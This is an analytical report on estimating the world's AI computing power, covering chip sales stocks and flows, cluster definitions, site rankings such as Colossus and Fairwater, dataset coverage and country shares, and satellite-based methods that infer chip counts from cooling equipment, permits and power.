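Sales totals can describe a stock, such as everything sold by the end of 2025, or a flow, such as sales during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2025 was 20 million H100e, it was about 6.7 million a year earlier, and 13.3 million were added in 2025. Additions in 2024 were about 4.9 million, which leaves 1.7 million from earlier years. Both 13 million and 20 million are correct figures for 2025, so a writer who quotes either has to say whether it is the flow or the stock.

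These numbers allow a rough estimate of the computing power running at the end of 2025. About 4.5 million H100e were sold in the last quarter, according to company figures listed by Voronoi, and with a one-quarter delay none of that would have been running yet. The table applies Epoch AI's bell curve for chip lifetimes to the rest, once with Epoch's average of five years and once with an average of three.

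| Million H100e at the end of 2025 | Average life of five years | Average life of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Sold since 2022 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Sold in the last quarter, not yet running | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Failed | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| **Running** | **15.4** | **13.6** |

The delay removes far more than failure does. Two-thirds of the computing power ever sold was less than a year old, so even the shorter life removes only about 12 percent of the chips that had started running. In early 2025 the same assumption removed roughly a quarter of the stock of Nvidia chips, because A100s and older chips made up more of it. A six-month delay would leave out the 8 million H100e sold in the second half of the year and put the running total near 12 million.

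A January 2026 headline in The Decoder described Epoch AI's sales total of 15 million H100e as "global computing capacity". Sales and capacity are different, but by this reckoning the headline was about right, because most of the chips in that total had been sold by October 2025 and would have been running by January.

As growth slows, a smaller share of chips will be waiting and a larger share will have failed, because the average chip will be older. If the total grew by only 1.5 times a year, a one-quarter delay would leave about 10 percent of chips waiting instead of 20 percent.

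### Running and busy

An operational chip is available for work but may be idle. Companies rarely publish how much of the time their chips are computing, and the nearest public substitute is power draw. A data center's average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its power capacity, and Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to idle time and maintenance.

The 60 to 80 percent figure does not measure how much of the time chips are busy, because an idle chip still draws some power and a busy one often draws less than its rated maximum. Cooling also takes more power on hot days, whatever the chips are doing.

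Large training runs also lose time when hardware breaks. The 268 GPU failures in the Llama run come to about five a day. The chips in such a run have to keep exchanging results, so one failure can hold up thousands of working chips.

Amazon's February 2026 statement that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed" means only that customers had reserved all of it. A customer who rents 100,000 chips but uses only half of them still subscribes to all 100,000.

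## What counts as one cluster

Strictly, a cluster is a set of accelerators on one network fast enough for all of them to train a single model together. Outsiders can seldom apply that test because companies almost never publish how they wire their sites, so most lists count the chips on one campus. Companies sometimes use the word for several campuses joined by long-distance fiber. News reports also mix in company-wide holdings, which are not clusters. For example, public reports put Meta's total at 350,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) could locate only 149,000 of them.

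Pilz and colleagues needed one definition for a dataset of about 500 systems, and they chose the contiguous campus, meaning a single unbroken site. Limiting a cluster to one building would have split clusters that span neighboring buildings. A limit of 2 or 5 miles would have required exact locations, which they lacked for most systems. With no distance limit, they would have had to judge whether each system's network could support large training runs.

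They also included campuses whose networks may be too slow for large training runs, because an owner can replace the network for about 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost. They excluded chips that they could not confirm were in one place, among them about 30,000 H20s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owns.

### The one-percent rule

To enter the dataset, a system must contain chips suitable for training AI models and, when it first runs, have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of the time. Suitable chips can usually do matrix arithmetic quickly in a format such as 16-bit and have high memory bandwidth. Pilz and colleagues compare systems by their highest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic.

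The threshold moves because hardware improves so fast. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. It was more than 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, so Summit was worth fewer than 4,000 H100s. A fixed minimum of 2,000 H100e would have excluded nearly every system from 2019, while one of roughly 40 H100e, or 1 percent of Summit, would have included any 2025 cluster of five eight-GPU H100 servers.

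Because the threshold moves, identical systems can be treated differently. The minimum was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a cluster of 1,500 H100s qualifies if it started in July 2024 but not if it started in March 2025. If the rule were applied to the largest site of late 2026, the minimum would be about 15,000 H100e. That would exclude a new cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $350 million at the estimated hardware cost per chip of Colossus.

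The dataset has 825 entries, but the analysis uses only 470. Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that fell outside the definition (85 of them too slow), 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be on a single campus, 15 doubtful reports and 113 systems that were only planned.

### One Colossus or two

Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites lists Colossus at 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Pilz and colleagues think the 200,000 chips were probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The two models have the same arithmetic speed, so the chip count and the H100e count were equal.

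They soon diverged. Epoch AI lists the site at 280,000 H100e from July 2025, except for a dip that autumn. Adding about 30,000 Blackwells to the original 200,000 chips would produce that figure, and would also fit the more than 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic rents there.

Epoch AI now calls this site Colossus 1 and lists Colossus 2 separately, but some trade publications treat them as one system. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* describes a single Colossus with roughly 770,000 GPUs in three buildings on both sides of the Tennessee–Mississippi line. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from Measured AI, gives the same number and dates it to early 2026, which looks too early. In April 2026 Epoch AI listed 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and 560,000 at Colossus 2, or about 450,000 chips in total if Colossus 2 held only Blackwells. The 770,000 probably included chips that had not arrived yet.

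By the end of November 2026 Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which is about 580,000 Blackwells. "Colossus" could therefore mean about 230,000 chips, 580,000 or 810,000, depending on which sites the speaker includes. Whether all 810,000 could train one model depends on the network between the sites, which a count of buildings and GPUs doesn't measure.

### Microsoft's linked sites

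In October 2025, Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* described Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as a supercomputer by itself. That month Microsoft started up a second Fairwater site near Atlanta, and it now describes the sites as one machine. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* uses the term "AI superfactory", and TechInformed quotes a Microsoft manager who called the network a "virtual supercomputer".

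Microsoft has some justification, because it built a dedicated fiber network between the sites. But distance slows the exchange of results during training, and Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* notes that even tens of meters of extra fiber cause measurable delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so a signal takes at least 5 milliseconds to cover the roughly 1,000 kilometers between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Covering 50 meters inside a building takes a quarter of a microsecond, about 1/20,000 as long. Training across campuses is still possible. Pilz and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at several campuses, and a definition that limits a cluster to one campus would exclude these cases.

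Epoch AI also estimates that the Wisconsin site had no AI chips running as late as 28 January 2026, months after Microsoft announced the connection, so the two Fairwater sites were not yet training anything together. The network may still have been useful from the start, because it also links older Microsoft supercomputers.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts the Atlanta site at 769,000 H100e. Adding the Wisconsin site's 450,000, an estimate from June 2026, gives 1.22 million. Colossus 2 had less than that in Epoch AI's data until late November. But if Microsoft's two sites count as one cluster, Colossus 1 and 2 should too, and together they had 1.39 million.

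### Which site is the largest

Even when every list counts single sites, which site is largest depends on the measure. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates as they stood until the last days of November 2026. The Nvidia chip counts are based on the assumption that every chip is a Blackwell worth 2.53 H100e.

| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power (megawatts) | Planned IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
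| New Carlisle (Amazon) | **over 1 million** | 818,000 | **1,037** | 1,925 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 440,000 | **1,112,000** | 946 | 1,531 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 | below 1,531 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 300,000 | 769,000 | 636 | below 1,531 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 180,000 | 450,000 | below 473 | **2,263** |

New Carlisle had more than twice as many chips as Colossus 2 but only three-quarters of Colossus 2's computing power. Fairwater Wisconsin ranked last on every measure except planned size. The leader changes again when clusters are ranked by planned computing power. Epoch AI's June projections put Meta's Hyperion first, with 3.7 million H100e in 2028, although it ranks only fourth by planned electrical power.

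New Carlisle then lost its lead in IT power. By 30 November Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, which put that site first in both power and H100e. Comparisons with other sites changed too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a cut in early November to the figure for Huawei's Horinger site, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e. The lower figure was 7 percent of Colossus 2's H100e total at the time and is 5.5 percent now.

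The estimates are too uncertain to settle a close ranking. Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, New Carlisle had only about a 60 percent chance of being larger when the estimates were 1,037 megawatts against 946. On the same assumption, Colossus 2 has about a 70 percent chance of being larger under the new figures. Estimates for heavily studied sites like these are probably better than average, which would make the ranking somewhat more certain.

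Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares Epoch AI's list with a SemiAnalysis ranking that joins linked campuses. SemiAnalysis put Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, at the top, and New Carlisle fourth. Google's clusters rank higher partly because their campuses are joined and partly because the ranking includes ordinary cloud computing. SemiAnalysis gave the Columbus sites more than a gigawatt but assigned only about 500 megawatts of it to AI. In Epoch AI's data for January 2026, three Google sites in and around Omaha add up to 237,000 H100e, about half of New Carlisle's 470,000.

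Claims about the largest site also go out of date quickly. In Epoch AI's record table, the lead in H100e passed to a different site six times between June 2025 and May 2026. Colossus 1 was first until June 2025, and Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* ranks it tenth by estimated power.

### Why the TOP500 misses most AI systems

The TOP500 is an unreliable guide to the largest machine because companies have little reason to enter. The test takes computers and engineers away from paying work, and competitors can learn a system's size from a published result. Pilz and colleagues note that companies prefer to announce selected systems in promotional posts. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid attention from American officials who impose sanctions.

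The test also ranks machines by the wrong kind of arithmetic for AI. Microsoft's Eagle, which has GPUs, scores less than 30 percent higher than Japan's Fugaku, which has none (5.6 × 10¹⁷ against 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second), but it is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. El Capitan, the American government machine that led the TOP500 in early 2025, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, which was not on the list. MLPerf and other tests suit AI better, but few owners of large systems submit results.

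The list is still useful for the systems it includes. It often gives the number of accelerator cores, which Pilz and colleagues divided by the cores per chip to get a chip count.

### What share of the world a list covers

Analysts estimate coverage by dividing the computing power on their list by an estimate of all existing computing power. Pilz and colleagues made several such comparisons for early 2025.

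| Compared with | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and H200s produced | 20–37% |
| Google TPUs produced | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for China | about 2% |
| All AI chips produced, by number | 9–13% |
| Chips owned by eight large companies | about 15% |
| China's total 16-bit computing power | 10–20% |
| Systems behind the 25 largest training runs | about half |

Pilz and colleagues concluded that the dataset held 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the inputs are rough. The 830,000 H100s and H200s in the dataset are 18 to 33 percent of the 2.5 million to 4.5 million they assume were made, slightly less than the share they report. The share by number of chips also depends heavily on Google's TPUs. They assume more than 4 million of these, supposing that Google made 2 million in 2024, the same number reported for 2023.

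The systems in the dataset add up to roughly 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's later sales data imply a world stock of about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, so the dataset covered about 17 percent of it, which supports the published range.

Coverage is much better for the largest systems than for the rest, because companies publicize their most impressive sites. It also varies by owner, from 43 percent of Meta's chips to none of Apple's. Governments disclose more than companies do, so the private sector's share of computing power is probably higher than the dataset's figure of about 80 percent.

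Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists 13 sites that held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, or about 15 percent. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the hub's coverage at 44 percent, with 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

Published figures roughly reproduce the 46 percent. At the end of November the hub listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest by power average 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, so all 99 would hold about 17 million H100e if the others had the same ratio. World sales had reached about 31 million H100e by mid-2026. If that total kept growing at 2.6 times a year and chips take a quarter to start running, about 37 million H100e would have been running in early December, and 17 million is 46 percent of that. The exact match is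 partly luck, because smaller and older sites probably have less computing power per gigawatt.

The hub is a poor basis for a world total because the interval is so wide. Dividing the hub's computing power by 0.46 gives a total 2.2 times as large, but the ends of the interval give multipliers of 1.3 and 3.3.

The hub leaves out many small or old sites because it focuses on those that started running in 2024 or later and will have roughly 100 megawatts or more of IT power when complete. A company with fifty AI sites of 20 megawatts each would have a gigawatt of computing equipment, as much as New Carlisle, and could be missing from the list. Epoch AI also expects to miss some sites that are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumors or existing databases. It sometimes finds new sites while studying others, as it did with Amazon and Microsoft sites near Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, and it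 is expanding its use of satellite images to find more.

Anyone who downloads such a list also has to check it for stray entries. Epoch AI's record table includes a row called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site. Adding up the table would count Omaha's 140,000 H100e twice.

Part of the rise from 10–20 percent to 46 percent comes from a different definition of a cluster, not better coverage. Pilz and colleagues counted systems on one campus that could train large models, while the hub counts buildings near each other, networked or not, and includes sites that only run finished models.

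### Country shares from a partial list

In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75 percent of AI computing power in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. These are shares of the systems they found, and they match the world's shares only if the dataset covers every country equally well. The table shows how the shares change if coverage is unequal, assuming 15 percent coverage for all other countries.

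| Coverage | US share of the world | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 75% | 15% |
| US 20%, China 10% | 63% | 25% |
| US 10%, China 20% | 84% | 8% |

Pilz and colleagues consider their country shares reliable despite the low coverage because they checked China against an outside estimate by IDC, a market-research firm. The comparison put coverage of China at 10 to 20 percent, about the same as for the whole dataset. This reasonably supports equal coverage, but the range is wide enough to allow either of the unequal cases in the table.

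Changes over time in the dataset are harder to trust. China's computing power in the dataset grew 3.5-fold during 2024, but IDC's estimate grew only 1.7-fold. Coverage rose from 10 to 20 percent, so a doubling in the dataset's total came from finding more systems. Pilz and colleagues are also unsure whether China's share really reached about 40 percent at the start of 2022, as the dataset shows.

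The gap between the United States and China also depends on the unit. The 75 and 15 percent are shares of 16-bit speed, a ratio of 5 to 1. In H100e, the same dataset gives 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. Most of the difference probably comes from the conversion, because Pilz and colleagues divide each system's speed in its lowest available precision by the H100's 8-bit speed. This halves the value of any system that has only a 16-bit figure. Chinese announcements often leave out the chip type, which makes 8-bit figures harder to find for Chinese systems.

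Epoch AI's hub is even less suitable for estimating country shares. Most of its sites are in the United States, but it accepts smaller sites elsewhere to balance its coverage, so it can include a site in Malaysia while leaving out an American site of the same size. The 46 percent is also a worldwide figure, with no separate estimate for each country.

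## Estimating a site's chips from power and cooling

Owners rarely say how many chips a site holds, so Epoch AI calculates most of the figures in its list of data centers. Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which large sites remove through equipment on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates how much heat they can remove, converts that into IT power and divides by the power each chip needs. The chip type isn't visible in the images, so it has to come from other evidence, and getting it wrong can cause a larger error in the chip count than misjudging the cooling.

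### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news article, a social media post or a commercial database. These sources often name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's data centers in Indiana. When images are not enough, it searches for documents that give an address, such as permit applications.

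Finding a site from images alone is much harder, because a data hall looks a lot like a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises looking at the surroundings to tell them apart. A large building with loading bays and trucks around it but no cooling equipment is probably a warehouse. The study's author is a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's data center project, so its support for Epoch AI's approach is not fully independent.

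Ready-made lists of sites need checking too. A Harvard-led team began with 675 candidate sites from a data vendor and could confirm only 403 as hyperscale data centers from satellite images and building maps, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*. The confirmed list is probably too short, since the team left out smaller data centers and any it could not verify. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* reports that the team's 142 Virginia sites account for about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales, while the state's largest utility estimates that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. This comparison probably overstates how much the list misses, because the 28 percent is a share of one utility's sales rather than the whole state's.

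### What the images show

Three kinds of equipment mark out an AI data center.

- Cooling units stand on the roof or around the building. A cooling tower, which evaporates water, has a few fans several feet across. An air-cooled chiller is a box with a grid of small fans, and the ones at OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas have 24 each.
- Backup generators are thin rectangles in neat rows beside the building, without fans. Gas turbines for everyday power are larger and have round exhaust stacks.
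- Substations in the United States are gray lots full of metal frames and transformers. In China and the Gulf states they are often inside a building.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Telling generators from chillers requires pixels of about 50 centimeters, and counting a chiller's fans requires 30 centimeters or less. Recent images that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so analysts without a budget often use older ones.

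Images are most useful for checking what a company says about construction. In October 2024 Khazna, a Gulf data center company, announced it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found fresh earthworks in a free image from the day before. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it moved the end of the "initial project phase" to December 2026.

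In *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, found that satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months at Project Matador in the United States. The project's developer, Fermi America, describes it on its website as under construction.

As at New Carlisle, deciding which finished buildings are running can matter more than estimating their size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2025) uses a series of satellite images of the site. On one date, four of the eight buildings had roofs but showed no confirmed sign of operation, so Epoch AI left them out and estimated 412 megawatts of IT power and 509,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100e with all eight running.

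### What permits and utilities add

Owners often size their backup generators to carry the whole site, so the total generator capacity listed in an air permit is a guide to peak facility power. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much smaller than the load, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Other legal documents can help too, such as a tax agreement Epoch AI found for one Texas site.

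A site's own power plant can be a poor guide to its size. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Cleanview found permits for gas turbines at Abilene with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, and that an executive of Crusoe, the site's developer, put the plant at 300 megawatts. The campus takes the rest of its power from the grid, and its first phase needs 1.2 gigawatts. An estimate based on the turbines alone would be too low by a factor of three or four.

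Grid records alone can mislead as badly. When Elon Musk's xAI started the first Colossus in Memphis in July 2024, reportedly with 100,000 H100s, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis objected that the site was drawing only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4,000 of them. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) reports that he then found 14 mobile generators of 2.5 megawatts each in satellite images. With 8 megawatts from the grid, that made 43 megawatts, which he thought was enough for about 32,000 chips if xAI limited their power. This was eight times his first estimate but only about a third of the reported total.

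Photographs can show whether an owner is following its permits. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus, and that aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. xAI removed the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. For the Colossus 2 site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) notes that xAI put the turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, so a search of Tennessee's permits alone would miss them.

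Utilities occasionally give the capacity of equipment visible in satellite images. The Memphis utility marked two substations at Colossus on a satellite photograph and gave their capacities as 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation, about as large as the 150-megawatt one, appeared later. A writer for the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the extra power the utility had said xAI would receive.

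### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of several hundred commercial cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type and from visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

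total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the units also remove from power supplies and lighting. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE, which is the ratio of total facility power capacity to IT power capacity. Epoch AI uses 1.4 by default, or 1.2 where a hyperscaler runs the site, unless it has better evidence. Published average PUEs are similar. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, and the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts or more. Peak values should be slightly higher than averages because they have to cover hot days.

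The choice between a peak PUE of 1.2 and 1.4 affects the chip count only through the cooling overhead when the estimate starts from cooling units. It matters a good deal when the estimate starts from a company's announced facility power. A site announced at 1.2 gigawatts has 1,000 megawatts of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 857 megawatts at 1.4.

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is the best published test of the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent above the model's estimate.

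This confirms the step from fans to heat but not the step from heat to IT power. An analyst using only the formula would divide 210 megawatts by a cooling overhead of at most 1.2 and credit each building with at least 175 megawatts of IT power, more than twice the 79 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists. Google may have installed spare towers, or the nominal rating may be far above what the building needs.

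### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips follows from the IT power:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one package. The server overhead accounts for the other parts of an AI server, such as ordinary processors and networking, and the IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for all chips. The product of the two overheads is 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, and Epoch AI uses the same figure for servers from other makers.

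A Blackwell package in a GB200 rack has a rated power of 1,200 watts. For a site with 100 megawatts of IT power the calculation runs:

- 1,200 watts × 1.74 = 2,088 watts of IT power per package
- 100 million watts ÷ 2,088 watts = about 48,000 packages
- 48,000 packages × 2 = about 96,000 dies
- 48,000 packages × 2.53 = about 120,000 H100e

The overheads can be checked against the power of a whole rack. Without the 1.14 for outside equipment, the formula implies 132 kilowatts for 72 packages. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the rack at just under 150 kilowatts, a quarter of the nearly 600 that Huawei's rival system draws. That is about 13 percent above the formula's result, but "a quarter" is a round figure.

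If the number of chips is already known, the same relation gives the power. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply about 50,000 Blackwell chips in each of the eight buildings. At 1,830 watts of server power per chip and an IT overhead of 1.14, each building needs 104 megawatts of IT power, close to the 103 that Epoch AI lists. Epoch AI trusts estimates based on a chip count more than those based on cooling, but a chip count is harder to get.

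The next table repeats the 100-megawatt calculation for other chips. The H100 row uses the same overhead of 1.74. The Trainium2 row uses the power per chip implied by Epoch AI's estimates for the first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle. The Ascend 910C row uses ChinaTalk's power figure for Huawei's 384-chip system, multiplied by 1.14.

| Chip | IT power per package (watts) | Packages in 100 megawatts | H100e |
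|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 875 | 114,000 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,218 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,780 | 56,000 | 43,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell in a GB200 | 2,088 | 48,000 | 120,000 |

For the same electrical power, a site with Blackwells would have the fewest packages and the most computing power. An analyst who assumed Blackwells at a site that held Ascend 910Cs would underestimate the number of packages by about 15 percent and overestimate the H100e by a factor of 2.8.

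Patel's 2024 estimate gives some support to the H100 row. He estimated that 100,000 H100s would need around 155 megawatts, or 1,550 watts each. The formula gives 1,218 watts of IT power per chip, which becomes 1,460 watts with a peak PUE of 1.2 and 1,700 with 1.4.

When nobody has said which chips a site holds, Epoch AI infers them from its ownership data, using the chips the owner was buying a quarter before the site started. It assigns B200s to a Microsoft site that started by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 to a Google site that started in early 2026. This risks circular reasoning, because Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns, and some of those for Amazon, come from its analysis of those companies' data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the parts of the ownership data that do not depend on the sites.

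Epoch AI estimates that every building at the Omaha site uses 79 megawatts, but it attributes more computing power to each new building than to the last. An estimate of computing power based on a building's power therefore also depends on when the building opened.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100e added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
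| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 |

The tenfold rise comes entirely from assuming that Google fills each new building with its newest TPUs. If Google had moved older chips into building 3 instead, the site would have about 136,000 H100e rather than 199,000. The assumption is reasonable, since a company short of power has good reason to put its most efficient chips in new buildings. Satellite images can't confirm it, however, because the roof would look the same either way.

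### How close the estimates come

According to product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value. At those ratios, a cooling estimate of 100 megawatts would correspond to a reference value of 85 to 130 megawatts.

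The 77 to 118 percent range probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference values, and the errors were larger before the adjustment. The factor of 1.4, which Epoch AI expects to hold for about 80 percent of its estimates, is a better guide for a new site. Applied to the worked example, it gives a range of 71 to 140 megawatts around the estimate of 100, and 34,000 to 67,000 Blackwells.

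Epoch AI has six estimates of Abilene's power capacity, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy. Eight buildings at 147 megawatts total 1,176 megawatts, which agrees with the 1.2 gigawatts that Crusoe's executive gave in September 2026. If Epoch AI had used the highest estimate and scaled the chip count to match, Abilene would have come to 1.3 million H100e and ranked above Colossus 2 for much of the autumn.

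Forecasts are another test, since nobody can adjust them afterwards. In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, close to the 1.475 million it estimated a year later. Both figures are Epoch AI's own, but others have dated some of the milestones it forecast. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass a gigawatt of facility power in January 2026. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) dates this to March, based on its own satellite analysis.

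The Federation of American Scientists' study is more cautious about precision. It gives the range of Epoch AI's power estimates for the first Colossus as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts and describes this as consistent with the published figure of 300. That is correct, but a range that wide would also fit many other sites.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use are difficult to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Later evidence on power mostly supports the Federation, because an estimate within a factor of 1.4 is good enough for many purposes. But Heim and Pilz were right about chip type, which Epoch AI still has to infer from sales and ownership.

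### Where the method breaks

The largest known error in these estimates came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, nearly four times the 400 megawatts that ChinaTalk assumes in its cost comparison. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan because they do not evaporate water. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error that only doubled the estimate for a less familiar site might have gone unnoticed.

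The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI has to rely instead on company statements and comparisons with similar buildings. It expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. Thermal imaging may eventually help. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones at some sites, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests trying satellites. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters apart.

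An estimate based on backup generators can be too low if the owner installs fewer than the site needs. Missing permits are a problem especially for planned buildings. A half-built site has little cooling equipment to count, so the permit may be the only evidence of its final size. Local governments in the United States differ in what they publish, and many countries publish nothing useful.

### Horinger: an estimate without permits

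Without permits for Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, began with images of the site, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, and its equipment had not changed for at least six months. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power per unit of space as the industry average, so they concluded that the northern buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the western and southern zones have dense cooling, and their estimated IT power is 286 megawatts, based on the cooling model.

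The images also suggested which of the four buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning while the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also treats cars outside a finished building as supporting evidence. Three buildings showed enough of these signs to be judged running. For the fourth, the report relies on a local government notice that the building had completed its acceptance filing around 23 September, and adds three months for installing servers.

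The directory multiplies the 286 megawatts by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, to get 216 megawatts for all four buildings and 170 for the three in operation. This adjustment is weak because the share covers the whole district, and Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller than the other data centers there. If the three running buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of the published 81,000.

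Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks on the site's power, 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 megawatts from the backup generators. If these are equipment ratings, they have to cover cooling as well as computing, and they fit 216 megawatts of IT power better than 286, which would be some evidence for the occupancy adjustment.

The chip type is easier to guess at Horinger than at most sites because the owner, Huawei, makes its own chips. Cottier and Bye matched the dates the buildings started up to Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and use, and estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. They consider this plausible because the 910Cs would be only about 11 percent of all those sold by the end of March 2026. That shows the number is possible but hardly confirms it separately, since the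 choice of chips came from the same sales estimates.

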